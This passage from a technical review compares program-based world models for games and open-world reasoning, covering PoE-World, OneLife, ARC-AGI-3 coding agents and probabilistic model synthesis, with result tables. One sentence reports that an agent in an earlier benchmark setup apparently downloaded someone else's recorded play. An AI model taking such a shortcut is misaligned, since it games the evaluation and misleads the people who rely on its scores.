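PoE-World replaces the single program with hundreds of small ones, called experts. Each expert covers one attribute of one type of object, such as the player's horizontal speed. One might state that pressing LEFT on a platform sets this speed to −2, and another that touching a skull kills the player. The model multiplies their predictions together:

P(next observation | history) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next observation | history)^θᵢ

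Here pᵢ is the prediction of expert i, and θᵢ is the weight given to that prediction. The system treats the attributes as independent given the history, so it can do this calculation one attribute at a time.

Take a player who stands on a conveyor belt and presses LEFT. Expert A covers the LEFT button and predicts a speed of −2. Expert B covers the belt and predicts −1. Suppose only three speeds are possible, and each expert gives its own prediction a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1:

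| Next speed | Expert A | Expert B | Product, both weights 1 | Product, weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

With equal weights, the products are 0.08, 0.08 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum gives the fourth column. Raising A's weight to 2 squares its probabilities, which makes −2 eight times as likely as −1. If the player in the recordings moved at −2 in about eight of every nine such moments, fitting would push the weights towards a difference of about 1.

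When the player steps off the belt, B's condition no longer holds, and B gives every speed the same probability. This equal factor cancels when the products are divided by their sum, so the prediction depends only on A. This is why the system multiplies the experts' probabilities instead of averaging them. If one expert gave the right answer a probability of 0.8 and nine irrelevant experts each gave it a third, the average would be only 0.38.

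### How PoE-World learns

Learning starts from a recording of less than a minute of play. The software describes in words what changed over a few frames and prompts GPT-4o for possible causes. If the player moved upwards while touching both a ladder and some unknown object, GPT-4o may give either as the cause. It then turns each explanation into a Python function. Ten modules do this with different prompts, for example about the effects of buttons or how objects move by themselves. Many of the explanations are wrong, but the next step can filter them out.

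That step uses gradient descent to fit all the weights at once, making the recorded play as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. Because the programs are fixed, gradient descent can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The system then deletes every expert with a weight below 0.01. These deletions have little effect, because at that weight an expert like those in the table would change the odds by only about 2%. The system repeats the whole process as the agent plays and collects new observations.

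In PoE-World, the language model writes ordinary deterministic code. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that this worked much better than asking for probabilistic programs, presumably because plain Python is far more common in training data. The software then assigns some probability to values the code didn't predict, as Jha and colleagues' system does. PoE-World ignores code length when scoring a model, so it departs from the description-length principle even though it is a form of program induction.

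The experts can use the full history of the game instead of a shared set of hidden variables, which keeps them separate. For example, if one expert depends on how long the player has been falling, it can compute that from earlier frames without any change to the others.

Multiplying approximate predictions can still produce impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet have sunk into the floor. PoE-World therefore learns hard constraints, which are functions that return 1 for an acceptable scene and 0 otherwise:

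P(next observation | history) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next observation | history)^θᵢ × [1 if at least one constraint holds, otherwise 0]

One constraint for Montezuma's Revenge requires the player's feet to line up with the top of a platform, and another requires the player's body to line up with the center of a rope. A scene has to satisfy only one of them because the game breaks physical rules. For example, a player climbing down a ladder overlaps the platform attached to it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues expect that a model of the real world should require all its constraints to hold.

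### What PoE-World achieved in two games

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on Pong and on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the first reward, a key worth 100 points, takes at least 100 well-chosen actions to reach. They also rearranged the parts of each game to make a variant, for which they gave no demonstration. They compared PoE-World with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a neural network without a world model, and with WorldCoder, which used the same planner as PoE-World.

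| | Pong | Pong with three balls and three opponents | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge with a new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World needed fewer than 1,000 frames of demonstration and at most 3,000 steps of its own play. The demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge never reached the key, so the agent could not simply copy it. This is a striking result for so little data, but the Pong score is less impressive. A game ends at 21 points, so −12.33 means PoE-World lost by about 21 to 9. PPO needed over a million steps to beat that score, but after 20 million it was winning by about 21 to 4.

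Some planning attempts in Montezuma's Revenge also failed, despite the steady score of 100. Only five of nine reached the key, and only four of nine did on the new map. The planner makes some random choices, so the researchers ran it three times on each learned model and counted the repeated runs as part of training, which probably explains the perfect average.

PoE-World's learned model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines of code, which may make it hard to read, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100. WorldCoder's model let the player fly around the map and sometimes included bullets that the game doesn't have. PoE-World's captured how platforms and ladders restrict movement, but it predicted the next observation exactly in only 31% of 1,000 frames of random play, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. For individual attributes of moving objects, PoE-World's accuracy was 76% and WorldCoder's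 was 58%.

Removing the hard constraints left exact accuracy almost unchanged, at 30%, but the number of successful plans fell from five out of nine to two out of nine. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that the constraints limit the damage from bad predictions, so a long plan stays usable. But with only nine attempts in each condition, the difference could be due to chance.

The model also depended on a lot of human preparation. PoE-World learns from a list of objects rather than from pixels. The list comes from OCAtari, a tool that reads object positions from the game's memory, and this tool was unreliable enough that the researchers had to correct it by hand for each game. They tested only two games because doing this for the whole Atari collection was not feasible. They also wrote the function that determines whether two objects are touching, and the planner used the distance to a goal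 object as a guide. PoE-World is good evidence that a learned program can model the mechanics of an Atari game once someone has identified the objects.

### Worlds with more randomness

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) applies the product of programs to a less predictable game. Its system, OneLife, learns from a single episode in Crafter-OO, a version of a survival game with crafting, combat and zombies that chase the player. A language model controls the exploration, with general knowledge of survival games but not of this game's rules, and it receives no rewards. OneLife then generates laws using a single general prompt instead of PoE-World's specialized prompts.

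Each law has a precondition and an effect. The law for making a stone pickaxe, for example, applies when the player chooses that action while holding at least one wood and one stone. Its effect removes one of each and adds a pickaxe. Laws may conflict. One law predicted that skeletons move at random and another that they stand still, so the fitted weights blend the two predictions into one distribution.

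To test the model, Khan and colleagues mixed the true next state with illegal alternatives, such as a tool that appears without the materials for it. Each test had 7 to 11 candidates:

| Method | True state ranked first | Edits needed to correct a predicted state |
|---|---|---|
| OneLife | 18.7% | 8.8 |
| OneLife's laws without fitted weights | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| OneLife's laws with PoE-World's fitting | 10.8% | 10.6 |
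| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 27.2 |
| Random model | 8.5% | 121.5 |

OneLife ranked the true state higher than PoE-World's method did in 16 of 23 scenarios, but it still put an illegal state first about four times out of five. The reason for its advantage is unclear. Khan and colleagues argue that irrelevant experts in PoE-World add noise, whereas OneLife leaves inactive laws out of the calculation. But a prediction that gives every value the same probability cancels out of the product, as in the conveyor-belt example, and doesn't affect the fitting either. The gain may instead come from a difference in how the two methods handle attributes that a law doesn't change.

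The planning test was more encouraging but very small. It compared two researcher-written plans for each of three tasks, and the model correctly predicted the better plan in all three. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight. In one task, the model estimated that making a sword before fighting zombies would deal 2.03 units of damage per second, compared with 1.67 for fighting immediately. The true figures were 2.0 and 1.0.

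In CASSANDRA, Lymperopoulos and colleagues divide the variables of a simulated business into those that follow fixed rules and those that vary by chance. A language model writes code for the first group, such as the cost of a new ride, and repairs it function by function. Each repair has to improve predictions on both the transition that failed and separate validation data. For the second group, such as the number of guests, the system learns a Bayesian network in which a small neural network predicts each variable from the ones that influence it.

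A language model also helps choose that network's structure by proposing which variables affect which. A search then adds and removes connections. Each structure's score combines how well it fits the data, a penalty for extra connections, and the probability that the language model outputs "yes" when asked whether the structure agrees with the written description of the business. This is close to the Bayesian method of multiplying likelihood by prior, with the language model supplying part of the prior.

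In a theme-park game, agents that planned with CASSANDRA avoided bankruptcy for 50 days in 95% of 36 runs, while the alternatives survived in 8% to 47%. One alternative, which used the same code but predicted each random variable separately, survived in 29%. Separate predictions can combine few guests with record sales on the same day. In a simpler coffee-shop game, the full version finished with about twice as much money as the version with separate predictions, although their prediction errors were statistically the same.

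People again supplied part of the model by deciding in advance which variables were random and, in the theme park, choosing six important ones to model. The training data came from an agent that planned with the real simulator. The finished model is only partly readable. Anyone can see that customer satisfaction influences the number of customers, but a neural network determines by how much.

### Hidden information

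Card games pose a different difficulty because players have to plan without seeing each other's hands. Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write models of ten games, including four they invented so that the rules could not be in its training data. For each game, Gemini received the written rules and five recorded plays. Its code had to list the legal moves, update the state, determine what each player can see and award the points. The software turned every recorded move into tests and sent failures back to Gemini for repair until all tests passed or it reached its limit on calls.

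The agent chose moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations in the model and favors moves that turn out well. In the five games without hidden information, the models were accurate enough that the agent played about as well as one with the game's real code. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose its moves directly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage over direct play in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but it disputes that passing such tests makes a model good enough for choosing moves.

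For the other five games, Gemini also wrote a function that guesses a hidden history, such as an order of dealt cards consistent with what the player has seen. The software can check a guess by replaying it in the model and comparing the result with the player's observations. A match shows that the guess is possible, but not that it is likely. A poker opponent who has just raised probably has a good hand, but a function that fills that hand with any unseen cards would still pass the test.

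The same check allows learning even when the hidden cards are never revealed, including after the game. The hidden states can't be checked directly, so the code only has to infer a history from a player's observations and reproduce the same observations from that history. The written rules discourage trivial solutions. In this setting, the inferred histories matched new observations 97% of the time in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, but only 67% in a bargaining game and about 10% in gin rummy.

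The method failed to produce an accurate model of gin rummy, even when the recordings showed every card. After 500 calls to Gemini, the model predicted only about three-quarters of test transitions correctly, because scoring a hand takes several dependent steps. The agent still matched or beat Gemini at nine of the ten games, including gin rummy, where Gemini often forfeited. These results are useful for hidden information but are weaker evidence for induction, since the language model was mostly translating written rules into code. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) goes further in that direction by training small language models to do the translation.

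### Exact rules and the limits of scale

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, measured how much depends on having the rules in writing. They call a program "verified" if it has the right form and runs in a sandbox without breaking conditions that people have declared, such as that a quantity can't be negative. A second language model may also review it. These checks don't prove that the program matches the real rules. With a small language model of 3 billion parameters, the checks accepted every program, but none was correct in every case.

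Correct code, however, stays accurate over any number of steps. A model that makes a mistake on 5% of steps has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without one. Schwoebel and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter language model the rules of three small worlds. The programs it wrote predicted all 24 test sequences of 20 steps exactly, but the language model got none of them exactly right when it had to produce each next state itself.

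This success did not extend to larger sets of rules. When the researchers asked for a single program that combined several interacting rules, average accuracy fell from 100% with 4 rules to 53% with 8, 25% with 12 and 15% with 16. They tested only one language model this way, and it was small, so a stronger model would probably handle more rules before its accuracy fell.

Removing the written rules caused a more lasting loss of accuracy. One of the worlds simulates a software project, in which technical debt (extra future work created by rushing) creates new bugs. The number of new bugs is the debt divided by four, rounded down. From 1,000 recorded steps of random play, the 7-billion-parameter model produced a program that was right on 43% of test cases, compared with 100% from the written rules. The program did equally well when the quantities were ten times larger. A small neural network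 trained on the same recordings scored 40% on ordinary cases and 0% on the larger ones.

Larger language models did no better. One with 30 billion parameters reproduced about 90% of the recorded steps but was right on only 33% of the test cases. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute this to the data, because random play rarely builds up enough debt to reveal the rule. In a follow-up, they supplied 108 candidate rules and let an agent choose the actions that would best distinguish them. The agent found the correct rule in 11.2 steps on average, while random play took 14.7 and never identified the rule in two of the five cases.

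### Whether splitting removes the search or moves it

With ten choices for each part, a single 500-part program has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible versions, while a hundred separate five-part rules have only ten million candidates in total. Splitting a model into small programs therefore removes the exponential growth, provided that the system can judge each rule without knowing the others. PoE-World comes close to this by generating many rules and using weights to select among them.

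In a direct comparison, PoE-World did much better than WorldCoder with the same planner and the same $20 budget for the language model. This supports splitting a world model into parts but doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because PoE-World also allowed for uncertainty and had prompts designed for particular kinds of event. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that splitting is independent of using code, since people can divide neural networks into parts too. They consider modeling even an Atari game with a single program intractable. That may already be too pessimistic, because coding agents have become much better at long programs, as *Code World Model* (2026) notes. In that paper's system, a coding agent maintains the state of a world in code while a neural network produces the video.

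Much of the search happens before the language model writes any code. People do part of it when they choose the objects, attributes and random variables, because those choices determine which changes a short rule can explain. Another part happens in the language model's training. GPT-4o can guess that a ladder lets the player climb because people have written so much about ladders. Replacing the object names with random strings, as in Wentworth's sprinkler example, would show how much the proposals depend on this knowledge. The planner also has to search through action sequences, and 100 actions with eight choices each allow 8¹⁰⁰ of them.

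Splitting also helps only with the number of rules, and some individual rules are hard, such as scoring in gin rummy. In the theme park, duplicate rides add less and less excitement according to a formula missing from the documentation. GPT-4.1-mini never found this formula when repairing a single program in the adapted WorldCoder. Giving the formula its own small program would make the error easier to locate but would not supply the formula itself.

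So splitting is an advance for worlds with many simple rules, as long as people or other software can first describe those worlds in suitable terms. For a rule that is itself complicated, most of the original search remains. Better language models should reduce that search, but they can't recover a rule from recordings that never show its effects. In the software-project world, an agent has to let the debt build up before any human or machine programmer can learn the debt's effects.

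## Whether a strong AI agent gains from keeping its world model as code

WorldCoder and its successors have a language model write its world model as a program. A strong coding agent might do just as well with notes in plain English and a few throwaway scripts for calculations. Most of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal.

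### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the games, describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game's first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules in harder ways.

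The score for each level is based on the square of the ratio between the number of actions taken by a typical person who completed it on first seeing the game and the number the agent needs. If the person took 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Reasoning and running code don't count as actions, so an agent with an accurate world model can test moves in it without lowering its score. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1%.

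Only 25 of the 135 games are public. They are easier than the rest, and developers can tailor their systems to them, so the foundation does not accept scores on them as evidence of general ability. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games that it doesn't publish.

### How earlier models failed

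ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of play by two models from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively on the semi-private games. Most often, the models noticed what an action did but didn't work out how it could help them win. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it to paint a target picture. Within six steps, Opus had seen that one key turned the bucket and another poured paint, but it never combined the two actions.

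The models also mistook new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply. Sometimes they won a level without understanding it. Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered. ARC Prize concludes that Opus tended to compress its observations into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 struggled to compress them at all. The GPT-5.5 records came from a test mode that encouraged it to explain itself, so they may not reflect its normal play exactly.

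Writing the theory as code might prevent some of these failures, because replaying the record through the code would expose rules that contradict it. But a wrong theory that happened to fit the first level would still pass this check.

### An agent that writes, checks and simplifies a model

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tested this approach with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (LILO used an older model of the same name). As it played, Codex had to fill in templates for a Python world model: one for how the game changes, one for converting between the screen and the model's internal state, and one for planning. Supporting programs ran replay checks and carried out plans one action at a time, stopping as soon as the game departed from the model's prediction.

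The software also repeatedly prompted Codex to simplify its code by replacing special cases with shared rules. Rodionov describes this as a practical substitute for minimizing description length, a quantity the system never calculated.

With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12% on average. With GPT-5.4, it completed eight and scored 41.29%. The results varied widely, and GPT-5.4 scored 100% on one game where GPT-5.5 scored 57.80%. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes committed too early to a wrong model and kept refining it instead of considering alternatives, much as Opus did with its theories. Every run used the code, the simplification and the checks together, so the study couldn't show which of them helped.

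### Four versions of the same agent

Rodionov's follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification...?* (2026), separated them by comparing four versions:

- The text version had to keep a written description of the game.
- The code version also had to maintain a simulator and planning code, organized however it liked.
- The simplified version received the same instructions, plus regular prompts to simplify.
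- The checked version added fixed templates, a requirement to reproduce every recorded screen exactly, and programs for testing this.

All four could run Python, so the study tested whether an agent benefits from having to maintain a program, not whether it benefits from access to code. Each version played each of the 25 public games once with each combination of two models and two effort settings, which control how much a model reasons. The table gives the average scores in percent:

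| Model and effort | Text | Code | Simplified code | Simplified and checked code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

Text beat plain code in both GPT-5.5 settings. Rodionov attributes this to maintaining a simulator, which took effort away from playing the game. Simplification helped in every setting except the weakest, where the agent may not yet have had a stable model to simplify. The checked version came first in all four settings, though by less than a point in one. Its advantage can't be credited to the replay checks alone, because it also had the templates.

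The choice of model often affected the score more than the choice of version. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 at the same effort raised the average across versions by about 24 points, and increasing the effort raised it by about 14. The gap between the best and worst versions within a setting ranged from 5 to 14 points. By Rodionov's weighted count, the checked version used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as the text version. With GPT-5.5, more reasoning was a better use of tokens than verifying a program. The text version at extra-high effort scored 7 points more than the checked version at high effort and used a third as many tokens.

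Each game was run only once, so small differences are weak evidence. On one game, with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the checked version scored 4.76 and the text version scored 90.56. That game alone lowered the checked version's average by more than three points, which is more than the gap between text and plain code in the same setting. The 7.69-point gap between text and plain code at high effort is stronger evidence, but it could still come from a few unlucky games.

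### What happens with stronger models

Rodionov then ran updated text and checked versions with GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model that OpenAI released in July 2026:

| Version and effort | Levels completed (of 183) | Score | Actions | Weighted tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, extra high | 178 | 92.34% | not reported | 32.3 |
| Checked code, extra high | 183 | 98.97% | 8,347 | 90.8 |
| Text, maximum | 183 | 95.97% | 10,111 | 30.6 |
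| Checked code, maximum | 183 | 98.77% | 7,758 | 103.5 |

At maximum effort, the text version completed every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135. Rodionov concludes that an agent this strong doesn't need a maintained program to complete the public games efficiently. The program still helped. The checked version used 23% fewer actions than the text version, but more than three times as many tokens. That could be a good trade where each action is costly or irreversible.

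These results may overstate how well either version would do on new games. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the public games came out, so the model's training data may have included material about them. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and blocked web access, partly because an agent in an earlier version of the setup had apparently downloaded a record of someone else's play. But a model might still recognize a game from the screen.

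Most of the improvement over a bare model came from setups that did not require a program. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) list a score of 13.3% on the public games for GPT-5.6 Sol without tools, and they measured 62.3% for the same model in ordinary Codex at maximum effort. Rodionov's text version reached 96%. The setups differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but written notes and well-timed prompts seem to account for more of the gain than checked code does.

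Zeng and colleagues' agent, Schema, provides stronger evidence for programs. It checks its program against the full history, uses the program to search for plans, and stops when a prediction fails. With Claude Opus 4.8, it scored 72.9% on the ten public games that take people the most actions, compared with 58.8% when the researchers replaced the program with prose. In a game about fitting pieces together, the program could list possible arrangements and test them, and the agent completed one level in 279 actions instead of 1,219.

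However, the advantage depended on what the agent could do with the program. The agent scored 59.2% without tools for searching the program, about the same as with prose, and 52.4% without the automatic stop after a failed prediction. One or two bad runs can noticeably shift an average over ten games, but these figures fit Rodionov's finding that code helps most when an agent also has good tools for testing it.

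In *Tycho*, a system by Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), the agent is free to ignore its program. With Claude Opus 4.8, an agent without a world model scored 79.07% on the public games. One that wrote its own scored 85.36%, and one that could ask a second agent to build a model scored 88.49%. When the software automatically triggered a repair after every failed prediction, the programs matched the recorded moves much more accurately, but the score fell to 83.07%. The scores of the three versions with programs were too close to rank reliably from one run each, but the extra accuracy brought no visible benefit. Lehmann and colleagues point out that a program can predict every move without identifying the goal.

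The comparison was repeated three times in November 2026 with four newer models. Every version averaged at least 98.68%, so the remaining difference was in the number of actions. Having a program reduced that number for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models. Anthropic's models didn't build a program unless prompted, but they also needed fewer actions when the software ordered repairs automatically. On these games, a program now helps a strong agent win in fewer actions but no longer determines whether it wins. The larger difference might return on harder games.

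### The notes GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself

Strong models have also started to write something like a symbolic world model without being told to. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra recorded objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation. One plan, `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, was a sequence of length changes to two mechanisms, identified by color number. Another note, `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, recorded the player's position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it faced. Astra's notes connected objects and rules to specific actions, whereas GPT-5.5 had often named the right idea without turning it into a plan.

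Astra went further when ARC Prize let it run code in PRO-LONG, a setup that keeps a searchable log of the whole game. Although it wasn't required to build a world model in code, for a maze with guards it wrote one program to find routes, then two more for combat and moving patrols, and a fourth that compared its predictions with the game.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models, an approach he has advocated for nearly a decade. He adds that nobody outside the company knows how robust the ability is or much about how the system works.

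The notes are also less readable than ordinary code. A reader can guess what `facing west` means, but `L8: hub q2 (8↓)` makes sense only to someone who has studied the game and worked out Astra's abbreviations. A replay check also can't test the notes directly, because they aren't executable.

### How much of the model was in the notes

ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games in two setups. In the standard setup, only the model's visible reply carried over to the next turn, so Astra had to write down anything it would need later. The other setup, called the provider adapter, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize could not see. It also used compaction, which condenses the earlier parts of a long conversation so that the model can continue.

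| Effort | Only visible notes carried over | Hidden reasoning preserved, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard setup is a reasonable test of whether the notes contain a complete working model, because on every turn Astra had to continue from what it had written, much like a person taking over with the same notes. Its score of 62.7% shows that the notes held a lot of useful knowledge. But the same model at the same effort scored 36 points higher with the provider adapter, which carried over more between turns, so the notes probably left out much of what Astra was using. On the games it completed in both setups, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, perhaps because it didn't have to keep working out things it hadn't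 written down.

But the gap doesn't mean that 36% of the model was hidden. The score squares the ratio of actions, so an agent that completed every level with 26% more actions than people would also get about 63%. And the missing information may not have been part of a world model, because hidden reasoning can include plans, rejected ideas and half-finished calculations, which help a player without describing how the game works.

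A larger problem is that the provider adapter changed two settings at once. OpenAI had found in July that the same two settings together tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Compaction, which summarizes earlier text, could help by itself because a long game produces more text than a model can easily use, and a good summary may preserve facts the model's own notes omitted.

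The bottom row of the table suggests that hidden reasoning isn't the whole explanation. With effort set to "none", Astra presumably did little or no hidden reasoning, so there should have been little to preserve. Its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, a larger gain than at maximum effort. Much of that gain must have come from something else, such as compaction or access to more of the earlier conversation. Testing each setting separately would show how much each contributes. Without those tests, the results show that Astra's notes were an incomplete record, but not that the rest of its world model was in its hidden reasoning.

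The gap between the two setups persists in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider adapter and 70.3% in the standard setup, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%. Models are therefore getting better at playing from visible notes alone, but they still play much better when they can use more than those notes, which also matters for supervising them.

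A coding agent may also rely on more than the program in its folder. Rodionov's agents normally kept one continuous conversation throughout a game, so even the text version's high score doesn't prove that its written description was complete. Schema provides better evidence that a program can store the knowledge itself. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, Schema learned early on that the player slides across ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after the software had condensed the conversation at least 20 times, Schema used the same rule to plan a 38-step route through a new ice maze, and the program predicted every step correctly.

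## Whether program models reach beyond closed, small domains

Schema could reuse its rule about ice after 25,000 actions because the ice never changed. Games are easy cases for program models in other ways too. Each game is itself a program, so a program that predicts it perfectly must exist. The objects are supplied, either as colored cells on a grid or as the list that PoE-World's object detector reads from the game's memory. An agent can also replay its record with almost no effort, which soon exposes many wrong rules.

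Outside games, a modeler can't count on having a list of objects, a complete set of causes, or precise definitions. Suppose someone wants to predict whether a colleague will be late for lunch. The system must first identify people and streets from camera images and sound. The delay may have a cause that nobody thought to include, such as a burst pipe. "Late" is vague, and ten minutes may count in one office but not in another. The lunch is also a social fact, which exists only because two people agreed to it. A fixed list of variables will eventually omit one that matters, but including every possible variable would make the model too large to run.

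### A new program for each question

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, suggest that people get around this by never using one model of everything. Faced with a new question, people retrieve whatever seems relevant, build a small model out of it, and reason inside that model:

P(answer | question, everything known) ≈ P(answer | small model)

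The left side is what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would calculate, but it would take an infeasible amount of computation. The right side is feasible to compute if the small model contains the right variables. Wong and colleagues call a system that works this way a Model Synthesis Architecture (MSA). In their version, the language model Llama 3.1 70B writes the small model as a probabilistic program, and a standard algorithm does the inference.

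They tested it on short stories about sports, which resemble the table-tennis program but can include anything. In one story, Kay beats Avery in the first match of a tug-of-war tournament but strains a shoulder muscle, which limits how hard Kay can pull from then on. The questions were about how strong the players are, how much effort they made in particular matches, and who would win a new match.

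The language model first translates each sentence into code. The sentence about Kay becomes a condition that uses two functions, `pulled_muscle_in_shoulder_in_match` and `beat`, neither of which exists yet.

It then writes, in English, the background knowledge that could connect the observations to the questions. For Kay's story, it wrote that strength varies widely, that stronger athletes probably try harder, that pulled muscles are rare, and that such an injury weakens an athlete in later matches. It also lists which variables depend on which. The system generates eight descriptions, uses the language model again to score them, and keeps the best.

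Finally, the language model writes a program that defines all the placeholders. This is a shortened version in the notation of the earlier examples:

```
strength(a)   = sample(a strength for athlete a, drawn once and kept)
effort(a, m)  = sample(an effort for match m, usually higher if a is strong)
hurt(a, m)    = sample(yes with probability 0.05)
pull(a, m)    = strength(a) * effort(a, m)
                * (0.7 if any_previous_time_inclusive(hurt, a, m), otherwise 1)
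beat(x, y, m) = average pull of team x > average pull of team y

observe(hurt(kay, 1) and beat(kay, avery, 1))
```

The system accepts the program if it runs and returns answers. It gets those answers by running the program many times and discarding every run that contradicts the story, as in the coin example. Each remaining run contains a full set of strengths and efforts, so the answers to all the questions come from the same model and are consistent with each other. The method is slow when the story includes something unusual. An injury has a 5% chance and Kay wins at most about half the time, so at most about one run in 40 is consistent with these two facts, even before the other matches are considered.

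A program this short is easy to read and criticize. In the English description, an injury in a previous match weakens an athlete, but the code calls a function whose name suggests that it also counts the current match. If it does, the program treats Kay as having beaten Avery despite a bad shoulder and will overestimate Kay's strength. Another story introduces Quinn, who is new to canoe racing. In the description, an inexperienced racer "is probably less strong", but the code defines an inexperienced racer as one whose strength and effort both fall below a threshold, so the program can't represent a strong beginner.

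### How closely the programs matched people

Wong and colleagues compared the MSA with human judgments in three experiments. Participants answered eight questions about each story, giving five answers to each so they could show how uncertain they were.

| Experiment | Participants | Stories | What the stories explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 18 | How strength, effort and results are related |
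| 2 | 80 | 18 | Which variables matter, but not how they are related |
| 3 | 20 to write new details, 20 to judge | 9 | As little as in experiment 2, plus one new detail, such as an injury or an energy drink |

In all three experiments, the MSA's average answers generally matched people's about as well as one random half of the participants matched the other half. Llama alone usually did worse, whether it answered directly or reasoned in writing first, but in the biathlon it and the MSA did about equally well. The MSA's lead was largest in the third experiment, which was meant to represent an open world. The researchers' handwritten programs could not be used in that experiment because they had no variables for energy drinks.

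Llama's errors suggest why the programs helped. When a fast athlete lost once to a slow one, Llama often rated the slow athlete as better, despite all the other results. A program with separate variables for strength and effort can attribute one surprising loss to a lack of effort.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a world that was only slightly open. Participants wrote 81 new details, and Wong and colleagues kept nine, choosing details about a single athlete and leaving out general ones such as rain. The system also failed to account for an injury's effect on later matches until the researchers supplied functions for "before" and "after". It could recombine concepts from the examples in its prompt but had difficulty producing new ones, which is much of what modeling an open world requires. It was also judged by its agreement with people, who may be wrong. Llama 3.1 is old,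 and Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to do better both alone and when writing programs, so the size of the advantage today is unknown.

*Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) shows how the same approach can handle vague words. In its block experiments, people read descriptions such as "a tall stack of red blocks" and judged whether a bump to the table would knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones. A language model wrote several physics simulations from each description, and the researchers averaged the results. "Tall" can mean a different number of blocks in each simulation, so the average allows for the vagueness. The averaged results predicted people's judgments almost as well as an earlier model that started from pictures. However, Tenenbaum, who also worked on the MSA, acknowledges that cognitive scientists wrote at least part of the code in every domain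 where such models predict people well.

### Where the general knowledge is

The MSA offers an answer to Byrnes's argument that a general world model would be too large to read. Tenenbaum denies that people have a "giant monolithic probabilistic codebase" and proposes small models that are quick to build and easy to discard. The general model is never written down, so no one has to read it.

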